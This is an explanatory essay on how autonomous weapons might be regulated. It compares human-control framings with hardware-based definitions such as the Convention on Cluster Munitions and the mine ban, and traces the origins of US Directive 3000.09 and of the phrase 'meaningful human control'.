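# Human control, hardware and other ways of framing the regulation of autonomous weapons

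## Autonomous weapons and the two questions usually asked about them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Definitions vary, but most include these elements. The UN group that deals with the subject settled on its own wording only in September 2026. UN documents usually add the word "lethal", and campaigners often say "killer robots". Governments have argued since 2013 about whether to ban these weapons, restrict them or leave them to the existing laws of war.

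To "select" a target, an autonomous weapon usually just compares a sensor measurement, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, with a target profile, the pattern it treats as a target. Software or a simple fuse makes the comparison, and a match triggers the strike. As a result, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the person who switches the weapon on does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what will set it off, or when and where. This process does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, along with the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already picked, as well as decision-support systems, which propose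 or rank targets for people who formally decide.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries its own warhead into the target, is the standard early example of an autonomous weapon. It is launched from a ground vehicle behind the battle zone and circles until its receiver detects an enemy air-defence radar, then dives on the source. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" in the brochure *HARPY* (2025) and advertises over 40 years of operational experience. IAI's product page also advertises that crews can launch the Harpy without knowing where the target is. According to *The Harpy*, an entry in the DIMSE database of Israeli arms exports, Israel sold Harpys to China in 1995. That was most of two decades before diplomats began to debate such weapons.

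On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place and its software picked the final target on approach, according to *NYT* (2026), the news site Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. The drone's developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The investigative outlet The Insider reported in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded beside it before reaching the tanks.

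The evidence for autonomy is physical. The drones in this series carried a camera but no antenna for an operator's signal, and the group of about six that flew that day transmitted nothing. Their computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the code and the stored terrain images. Most of this evidence came from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the Times did not show the one that killed. That may not have been the first lethal use of such a weapon. Tom's Hardware, in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, relayed Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of ten fully autonomous quadcopters that Ukraine sent to the front in 2024.

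### Who acts at each step of an attack

Armed forces treat an attack as a sequence of steps called the targeting cycle: gathering information, choosing a target, approving the attack, carrying it out and assessing the result. A person or a machine can do nearly any of these steps, and weapons differ mainly in the step at which a person hands over to a machine.

Before launching a Harpy, people learn that enemy air defences operate in some area and which radar signals to look for. The launch order is the only approval they give, so they approve the attack before anyone has chosen a target. The weapon selects the target later, in the air, when it detects a matching radar signal. It destroys itself in the strike, so people have to find out by other means what it hit.

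The pilot of an ordinary drone finds a target on a video feed, decides to attack and steers the drone towards it. Some of these drones now have terminal guidance, software that takes over for the last part of the flight, after the pilot has chosen the target. Meduza notes that until recently terminal guidance was the only way either side in Ukraine used machine vision at scale. Decision-support systems use software earlier, to sift information and propose a target. A person approves the target, and a conventional aircraft may then drop the bomb.

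People usually describe the degree of human control over a weapon in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, no one approves or supervises its attacks.

The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. According to the entry, the commander is not on the loop despite being able to switch the gun off, because the gun still selects and engages targets by itself. A supervisor who cannot react in time has only nominal control.

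A Swedish trial in January 2026, described by the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA in *Без втручання людей* ("Without human intervention", 2026), shows how little may separate the categories. A small drone flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and released its explosive. People had set the mission and its limits and pressed the start button. The human was on the loop, because a pilot stood by on a live link throughout, but did not intervene. Without that link, the same drone running the same software would make the same attack with the human out of the loop.

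The human's role can also vary within one family of weapons. Like the Harpy, IAI's Mini Harpy homes in on radars, but it adds a camera and a link that lets an operator call off the attack up to the last moment, according to a company statement quoted by the defence publisher Janes. A regulation on "Harpys" would have to specify which arrangement it covered.

### What the law already demands

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as to any others. Three of its duties come up often. Distinction requires parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and timing that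 spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

All three bind people, since a machine has no legal obligations. The ICRC insists that commanders remain answerable for judging whether an attack is lawful, whatever technical tasks they hand over. If the only human decision is to activate the weapon, the commander must make the legal judgement then, and it must cover every strike the weapon might make, everywhere it can reach, for as long as it stays active. Lawyers disagree about whether an "attack" by such a weapon begins at activation. The ICRC holds that it does, and it is hard to see when else a person could make the assessment.

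How hard it is for an autonomous weapon to distinguish military objects from civilian ones depends heavily on the target. An air-defence radar is a military object by its nature and will still be one an hour after the weapon is launched. A propane tank is a civilian object unless its use makes it a military one, and a camera that recognises the tank's shape can't detect who the gas is for. Proportionality is a problem even for the Harpy, because the radar it attacks may stand next to a block of flats, which a seeker tuned to radar signals can't detect.

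### Geneva and the rule of consensus

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which the parties attach protocols on particular weapons. One protocol restricts incendiary weapons. Another, from 1995, banned blinding lasers before armies had fielded them widely, and advocates of new rules on autonomous weapons often cite it. The convention has 128 parties, according to the Lausanne law professor Andreas Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to the policy site Digital Watch in *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group has worked on the subject since 2017.

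It works by consensus, as the mandate requires (United Nations, 2022), so in practice any one of the 128 parties can block a text by objecting. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the convention's review conference in November 2026, and that the conference ended without starting treaty negotiations.

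Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) give arguments for and against this arrangement. The UN General Assembly can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, and its lopsided votes on autonomous weapons suggest that a few states are holding up a treaty most others want. But rules that the large military powers reject would achieve little, and the CCW is one of the few places where those powers still discuss arms control.

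Consensus also affects what a rule is likely to be about. Every government must accept the wording, which favours phrases that each can interpret in its own way, such as "human control". At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the UN's automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control an important element of compliance with the law and added that states should decide for themselves what form it takes.

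### The criticism

Two questions dominate the debate over autonomous weapons: what kind of machine is this, and is a human in the loop? A Cambridge University Press blog post from around 2020 traces their appeal to two views of the weapon. Some participants regard it as a computer-controlled weapon like many before it. They see the legal issue as whether a state and its soldiers can use it lawfully, which leads to rules about equipment. Others see it as a stand-in for a soldier and ask whether the machine itself could obey the law, or whether it is moral to let it "decide" to kill. This view leads to rules about the soldier being replaced.

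Critics say that both questions leave out much of what makes these weapons dangerous. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, made this point early, in *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). It argued that autonomy is a characteristic of particular functions, which users may be able to switch on or off, rather than an object in itself. It also argued that a definition based on technical features and fixed too soon would be easy to get around. UNIDIR then asked whether the focus on keeping a human in the loop distracts from what kind of decision that person makes, how good the decision is and who answers for it. It cited an example from the campaign group Article 36, in which an operator is in the loop but only presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else.

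The objection is good but can go too far. Asking about human control has advantages, as UNIDIR granted. The question keeps attention on what people are responsible for, does not go out of date with each new sensor, and lets delegates without engineers take part. A narrow scope can also be useful. SIPRI warns that bringing decision-support systems into the Geneva talks could reopen the question of definition and force the group to start over.

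A rule could also address other things, such as the circumstances of use. The US Navy has had the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, since 1980, with little public objection. UNIDIR attributed this to the gun being used defensively, against incoming objects, in uncluttered surroundings. Most people would judge a similarly automatic weapon differently in a city, even if its degree of autonomy and the supervisor's role were the same.

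A rule could also address a weapon's technical behaviour: how predictable it is, whether its users can understand why it strikes, and what it responds to. In *Target profiles* (2020), Article 36 proposed regulating target profiles, since every system that finds and strikes targets by itself needs one.

Regulation could also cover the wider targeting network. As early as 2014, UNIDIR observed that a human decision to fire might rest on large amounts of data that machines had collected and interpreted. A rule that covers only the weapon would not apply to this earlier collection and interpretation of data.

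The number and speed of attacks also matter. The drone software company Auterion describes a test in Florida in January 2026 in which one operator directed several armed drones against several targets. It says the purpose was "collapsing the kill chain", which means shortening the time from decision to impact. A person might approve every one of those attacks but have only a second or two for each.

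Rules this different are easier to compare by asking the same four questions about each: which systems it covers, what it requires, whether outsiders can check compliance, and what harm it does not address.

A simple rule that a person must approve every attack would cover the Harpy and the Zaporizhzhia drone, neither of which allows for that approval. The operator with the fire button, however, complies with the rule in full. Compliance is also harder to check. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could infer from a missing antenna that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but an antenna in the wreckage would have shown only that somebody could have been. Even for the Phalanx's land-based relatives, which shoot down rockets and mortar shells, UNIDIR found contradictory published accounts, some describing an automatic mode and others a human in the loop for every engagement.

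## The Convention on Cluster Munitions: a ban defined by how a weapon is built

It is hard to establish after an attack whether a person approved it, and much easier to count the bomblets in an artillery shell. The hardware-centred framing uses this difference by treating a weapon as a physical object and defining it by its type, parts or construction. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) is the best case for this framing.

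A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. The submunitions hit whoever is in the area, including civilians, and those that fail to explode lie there like landmines, sometimes for years. A group of willing governments negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW and its consensus rule. They adopted it in Dublin in May 2008, and it came into force in August 2010. Its parties may never use, make, acquire, keep or transfer cluster munitions, or help anyone else do so.

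### Five conditions for an exemption

The treaty defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) then exempts any munition that meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each has a design meant to detect and engage a single target object
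- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

A munition must meet all five conditions to be exempt. The article gives their purpose as avoiding "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", but the conditions are proxies for this, and none of them mentions civilians or caps the harm. A submunition that fires only at a vehicle it has detected does not saturate the surrounding ground. Self-destruction blows up a submunition that has found nothing to hit. If that fails, self-deactivation irreversibly exhausts a component such as a battery, so that a submunition that reaches the ground intact can no longer work. The limit on numbers addresses both harms, because fewer submunitions cover less ground and leave fewer duds.

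The four-kilogram minimum is harder to explain, because weight in itself doesn't protect anyone. But a heavy submunition has room for sensors, and a shell can't hold many submunitions of that weight.

The United States, which never joined the treaty, tried to regulate the harm directly by capping the share of duds. In 2008 it decided to stop using its failure-prone cluster munitions by 2019 and to develop new ones with a dud rate below 1%. In 2017 it weakened the policy to allow the old ones until it had enough replacements, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). The article also shows why a dud rate makes a poor legal test. The manufacturer of Israel's M85 submunition, which has a self-destruct feature, advertised a "hazardous dud" rate below 0.1%. Researchers from Norwegian People's Aid later studied M85 strikes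 from the 2006 war in Lebanon and found that about 10% of the submunitions had failed to explode. Soft soil and old fuses raise the failure rate, and test ranges seldom reproduce these conditions. A limit on the number of submunitions in a shell avoids this problem because the number is the same in tests and in combat.

### A shell that finds its own target

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell shows how the conditions work in practice. A gun crew fires it at an area where they expect armoured vehicles. Above the area, the shell ejects two submunitions, which open parachutes and rotate as they sink. Their sensors, which combine infrared with millimetre-wave radar, sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral and search about 35,000 square metres, roughly five football pitches. If a signal matches the stored target profile, the warhead fires a metal slug down at the vehicle's roof, where the armour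 is usually thinnest.

In *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, the arms specialist Jenzen-Jones (2021) checked the SMArt 155 shell and four similar weapons against the treaty. SMArt 155 has two submunitions of six to seven kilograms, and each engages one vehicle. According to EDR Magazine's *SMArt is back!*, if a submunition finds no target, its radar acts as an altimeter and triggers self-destruction, with a battery shut-down as the second safeguard. The shell therefore falls outside the treaty's definition of a cluster munition, although most specialists would call it one on technical grounds. Two of the other weapons, the American CBU-105 and Russian RBK-500 SPBE-D bombs, fall within the definition.

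| Condition | SMArt 155 | CBU-105 | RBK-500 SPBE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Yes (2) | No (40) | No (15) |
| More than 4 kg each | Yes (6–7 kg) | No (3.4 kg) | Yes (17.3 kg) |
| Detects and engages a single object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Exempt from the ban | Yes | No | No |

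An arms consultant and the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the research arm of the campaign for the ban, both put SMArt 155 outside the convention's definition of a cluster munition.

SMArt 155 is also an autonomous weapon on the usual definition, because the submunition picks which vehicle to attack within an area chosen by the crew. Under the third condition, a munition qualifies for this exemption only if each of its submunitions can detect a target by itself. In 2008 governments treated automatic target selection as a safeguard for civilians.

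They had a point. BONUS, a similar shell from Sweden and France, also meets all five conditions. It ignores objects that are too high, too low or too wide, and fires only if the heat signal also fits. It searches its area in under four seconds, so the scene has little time to change. But the targeting condition concerns only a "single target object", so a submunition that destroyed a bus and left no dud would still meet all five conditions. Jenzen-Jones reports that older submunitions of this kind, some still in service, have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

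### Designing around the threshold

The CBU-105 is a difficult case for defenders of the treaty. It has a guidance kit, which SMArt 155 and BONUS lack, and Jenzen-Jones rates it the most precisely delivered of the five weapons. It meets the three conditions on how submunitions behave but fails the two on their number and weight. Jenzen-Jones quotes McGrath, a critic who argued in 2009 that neither number nor weight "can be shown to avoid indiscriminate area effects" or to reduce the danger from duds.

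Thresholds also give designers a reason to build weapons that fall just outside them. The CBU-105 releases ten canisters with four small warheads in each. If its maker produced a warhead weighing slightly over four kilograms, a canister dropped on its own would probably escape the ban. A bomb carrying fifteen of the Russian submunitions is illegal for treaty parties, but the same submunition comes in a rocket that carries five, which Jenzen-Jones thinks would be legal. The definition excludes weapons without explosives, such as an American dispenser from the Vietnam era that could release 17,500 metal darts.

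Part of the reply is that some of this is what the definition was meant to achieve. To get under the limits, a designer has to build a munition with a few submunitions that seek a target and then disarm themselves, and that weapon is likely to do less harm. Fewer submunitions also leave fewer duds. The munitions that treaty parties have destroyed held about 120 submunitions each on average, so if one in ten fails, each munition leaves twelve duds. Janes reports that SMArt 155's manufacturer claims a dud rate below 1% in German army trials, but even at 10% the shell would leave one dud for every five rounds. Jenzen-Jones warns, however, that a cap on submunitions may push an army to fire more rounds, with more chances for a shell to land in the wrong place.

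Meeting only some of the conditions does not exempt a weapon from the ban. The US Army's new XM1208 shell carries nine submunitions, according to Military Times (2025), one fewer than the treaty's threshold of ten, though that may be a coincidence. The submunitions burst in the air, and each contains 1,200 pieces of tungsten. The shell therefore appears designed to cover an area, in which case it would fail the single-target condition regardless of how many submunitions it carried.

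None of this justifies the four-kilogram minimum, since the CBU-105's warheads fit sensors and both safety features into 3.4 kilograms. Still, the treaty's negotiators had reason to distrust manufacturers' assurances. An American airman who called in sixteen CBU-105s in Iraq in 2003 said they had a dud rate of zero, but Jenzen-Jones notes that evidence from real use clearly contradicts this. Even an arbitrary minimum is useful if everyone can tell whether a weapon meets it.

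### Triggers and purposes

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The definition depends on what sets the mine off, not on its size or explosive content. The Claymore, a small mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is therefore legal when a soldier fires it by wire but illegal when a victim sets it off with a tripwire. This distinction is close to the question about autonomous weapons, and the ICRC has borrowed from the definition for its own proposal. But a tripwire is a physical part that a deminer can find.

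The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defines the banned weapon by its purpose. It prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It does not cover blindness that results incidentally from the legitimate use of a laser, for example against an enemy's optical equipment. Because the protocol sets no limit on power or wavelength, it is hard to get around with a new type of laser, but compliance is also harder to check. A laser built to disable sensors may also blind people, and then only the designer's purpose determines whether the weapon is legal. The cluster munitions treaty also uses the words "designed to", but outsiders can usually infer the purpose of a cluster munition from its parts.

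### Counting, destruction and stigma

Once governments agree on which weapons are banned, they can count them. Each party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions must report its stocks by type and quantity within 180 days. It must also give the dimensions, fuses, and explosive and metal content of each type, with colour photographs. It has eight years to destroy the stocks, unless the other parties grant an extension.

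By 2026, 42 parties had destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German summary of the campaign's annual monitoring report. The treaty allows parties to keep some munitions for research and training, and Germany keeps the most, with 50 munitions containing 3,150 submunitions. The Mine Ban Convention gives its parties four years to destroy their stocks. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2026) puts the total destroyed so far at over 53 million mines, and it is difficult to imagine a comparable figure for human control.

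But the parties report these figures themselves, and the cluster munitions treaty has no inspectors to check them. A government that doubts another's compliance can request clarification, which the other must provide within 28 days, and can then take the matter to a meeting of the parties. No party formally raised such a concern in the years up to 2026, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026). Even honest declarations can be wrong. In 2021 the United Kingdom reported that it had found and destroyed stocks it had not known about. Only about half the parties regularly file the annual updates the treaty requires.

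Defining a weapon by how it is built makes inspection possible, but governments still have to agree to it. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its stocks.

Researchers do much of the checking for cluster munitions after an attack, by identifying the remnants. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by a party to the treaty since its adoption. Remnants can show which weapon was used but may not show who fired it. In May 2026, someone used cluster munitions in northern Mali, which is a party, and the campaign's researchers could not confirm who was responsible.

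A recognisable object is also easier to stigmatise. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) describes the stigma as powerful. It also affects companies. In 2018 the Israeli firm Elbit bought the maker of a new cluster shell, the M999. After investors in treaty countries objected, Elbit cancelled the shell and promised not to build cluster weapons.

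But Israel's government had set up a state-owned company, Tomer, with no such restriction. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract with Tomer for the M999 shell under its new name, XM1208. The Intercept found that a 2024 US Army publication still listed Elbit as a production partner.

### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, becoming the first state to withdraw from a multilateral humanitarian treaty banning a whole class of weapons. Vanuatu joined that September, and the treaty now has 112 parties.

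The Mine Ban Convention has lost more parties. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. About 160 parties remain. All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), and Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines. Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead, but the other parties rejected the suspension that December.

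States outside the treaties have also become less restrained. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Landmines killed or injured at least 6,929, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against it. The same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would lift geographic limits on American use of mines.

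A clear definition can't make a frightened government keep a promise, but it does make the breach public. The departing states gave notice, waited six months and took the criticism, rather than trying to argue that their mines were something else. If their promise had been as loosely defined as "human control", they might have avoided both the formal withdrawal and the criticism.

### Why autonomy is harder to define this way

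Among the states that accept it, the ban on cluster munitions works because most of the harm comes from how the weapon is built. A munition that scatters a hundred bomblets and leaves some unexploded is dangerous almost anywhere people live or will return to. The danger of an autonomous weapon such as the Phalanx depends far more on its targets and surroundings. A ban on autonomy as such would cover the Phalanx and also SMArt 155, which the governments in Dublin deliberately left legal.

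The harmful feature also has to be visible in the weapon itself. It happened to be visible in the Zaporizhzhia drone because the antenna was missing. But engineers can give an ordinary piloted drone the ability to finish an attack on its own by changing its software, which leaves no visible sign on the outside.

A ban defined by how a weapon is built also requires the banned feature to stay the same after inspection. A count of the submunitions in a shell remains valid for years, because a factory would have to redesign the shell and make new ones to go from two submunitions to a hundred, whereas a weapon's software can change overnight.

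States can destroy their stocks of cluster munitions and close the production lines because submunitions have no civilian use. Civilians need computer modules like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone, so governments can restrict exports of them but will not destroy the world's supply.

The mine ban's definition comes closest to being usable for autonomous weapons, because it depends on what sets a weapon off, and that can be identified for software as well as for a tripwire. It would be harder to verify for a drone, though, because a tripwire can be physically examined. An inspector would need the drone's code and some assurance that the code wouldn't be changed later.

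## The US directive and the call for a ban in 2012: how human control became the central question

In 2008, the governments that banned cluster munitions treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard for civilians. By the end of 2012, campaigners and officials saw the same ability as a danger and human judgement as the remedy. Two documents published two days apart that November, one by campaigners and one by the Pentagon, did much to cause this change.

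### A call for a ban

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons". It sorted weapons by whether a human was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. The proposed ban covered weapons with nobody in or on the loop, as well as those whose supervisor had so little chance to intervene that supervision was only nominal.

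Most of the argument was legal. The report gave the example of a mother who runs shouting after her two children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier might see that she is afraid and the children are playing, while a machine might detect only three people approaching, two of them armed. The report also argued that machines lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing, and that nobody could fairly be blamed for a machine's crimes.

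Wittes (2012) replied to Human Rights Watch within two weeks, in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans to Discriminating and Proportionate Robots?* The title states the objection. Soldiers kill civilians by mistake, and sometimes on purpose. If a machine could one day tell a civilian from an attacker more reliably than a tired nineteen-year-old soldier, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. This is a problem for any case against autonomous weapons that depends on what machines can't yet do, because engineers may overcome those limits.

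### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*; Department of Defense, 2012). The directive required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, keeps that sentence but does not define "appropriate" (Department of Defense, 2023).

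The directive defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, and includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. So a homing missile fired at a formation that the crew has located is semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent to look for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

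A weapon's category can therefore depend on how its crew uses it. A missile that locks on to its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the intended target will be in view when the seeker switches on. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that the US military fields some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous on the basis of doctrine alone.

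Both kinds of weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Each must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or ask an operator. Operators must be trained, and the controls must show them clearly what the machine will do and what they must do themselves. If a weapon's software changes after its first operational tests, the weapon must be tested again to make sure its safety features still work.

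Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Among other things, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, that it takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the surroundings means a new review. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

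- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force

The last three exemptions apply only if the weapon's targets are equipment. An autonomous weapon meant to attack people needs the senior review unless the deputy secretary of defence waives it for urgent military need. Phalanx, the ship's gun that shoots down missiles, fits the second exemption. The directive therefore sorts weapons by their target, their purpose and whether a person supervises them, which are more criteria than its famous sentence suggests.

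The directive does not require a human in the loop. Its requirement concerns what a weapon's design must *allow*, so an autonomous weapon with no supervisor can pass review. Lawfare, the national security law site, says many people inside and outside the Pentagon wrongly believe that the directive bans certain weapons, when it only determines which ones need extra scrutiny. A former official from the office that rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups imagined secret stocks of killer robots, while many people inside the department thought autonomous weapons were prohibited. In 2018 the US government told the Geneva group that judgement over the use of force does not mean manual control of the weapon, and that people can exercise that judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use it.

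The 2023 revision added the department's 2020 principles for the ethical use of AI, the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, and a working group to support the reviews. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Changing that phrase would have been very significant because it was central to the American position at the UN, according to CNAS (2023), the Washington think tank of Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 text. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint.

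Outsiders can't tell how well the directive works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either the department had proposed no weapon that needed one, or it had granted waivers. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked repeatedly whether reviews had taken place under the new text, the department would not say. Parties to the cluster munitions treaty must report how many shells they hold, but the public can't learn whether the directive's main safeguard has ever been used.

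### From a British pledge to a Geneva phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from a dispute about a British government promise. Ministers had said that the operation of their weapons would always be under human control. In a paper published in April 2013, the campaign group Article 36 asked what this promise meant and called for a legal duty to keep every individual attack under *meaningful* human control. The group added the word "meaningful" to rule out control by an operator who just presses a fire button whenever a light comes on.

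In a later British version of the pledge, human control meant that a person would be "involved in setting appropriate parameters". Bode and Huelss (2017) asked whether a programmer writing the weapon's algorithm would qualify. British doctrine also reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. No such machine existed, so Britain could promise not to build autonomous weapons and still build a weapon like the Harpy.

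The diplomatic timetable helped the phrase catch on. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts the events of 2013. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, began in April. In May, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, asked countries to adopt national moratoria. In November, 117 parties to the CCW agreed to hold the first meeting of experts the following May. Delegates arrived at that meeting with no definition of the weapon, though they already had a phrase for what people feared losing.

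Human control took several years to become the central question. According to *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021), confusion over definitions plagued the first two or three years of the talks, and some governments complained about the lack of a definition in order to delay. By about 2020 a duty to keep human control was moving to the centre of the talks, but the phrase "meaningful human control" had less success. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The eleven guiding principles that the parties adopted in 2019 require human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons and refer to "human-machine interaction", but not to meaningful human control. The September 2026 text uses "control and human judgment".

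Outside the CCW, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed in October 2023 for new rules by 2026. Their demands included human control over life-and-death decisions, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and limits on what other autonomous weapons could target and on where and for how long they could operate. By then, even leading advocates of human control wanted other rules alongside it.

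### Why the debate settled on a person's presence

One explanation is that defining an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without human intervention makes restoring that intervention the obvious remedy. *Losing Humanity* and the directive both defined the weapons this way, and they appeared too close together for either to have copied the other. But the definition can't explain everything, because weapons had been hitting targets that no human had individually chosen for decades before this became the main complaint about them. Nobody chooses the individual victim of a landmine or the particular vehicle that a SMArt 155 submunition hits, yet the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions concentrated on dead and injured civilians.

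Human control also matters for responsibility, because the law binds people and somebody has to answer for an attack. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives a soldier's version of this argument. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement in the same place. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, and it fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that Ramos had made the decision and was responsible for it.

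A human decision didn't prevent that mistake, and Ramos grants that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have. But the human decision did make clear who had to answer for the mistake. Responsibility requires a person in charge, who need not be present at the moment of the attack. A commander who launches a Harpy can answer for what it does if they understand the weapon and the area. An operator's presence can even mislead people about who is responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they could barely influence.

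The argument from dignity goes further by treating the human decision as valuable in itself. Heyns argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people, even if it could comply with the law. On this view, a person killed by a machine for matching a pattern suffers a wrong that a more accurate sensor wouldn't remove. This is an answer to Wittes because it doesn't depend on robots performing badly.

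It is less clear that the dignity argument applies only to autonomous weapons. An artillery crew that shells a map reference doesn't consider the humanity of the people there either. The argument hardly applies to a Harpy that destroys an unattended radar. At most it supports a rule about attacks on people, which is narrower than a rule about human control over weapons in general.

The phrase's vagueness gave diplomats a more practical reason to like it. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof showed that governments could all endorse the principle while disagreeing about what it requires. One could take it to require informed approval of each action, another could be content with a supervisor's veto, and a third could regard the original programming as enough control. Crootof sees benefits in this, because an imprecise standard can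 attract wide support and adapt to weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

Crootof also wanted limits on how this vague phrase could be interpreted. No interpretation should permit an attack that breaks the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Nor should a government put human control ahead of those rules, for example by insisting on a human decision where a machine would protect civilians better. These limits are sensible, but they don't resolve the hardest disagreement, because the third government will say that its programmed weapon obeys all of those rules.

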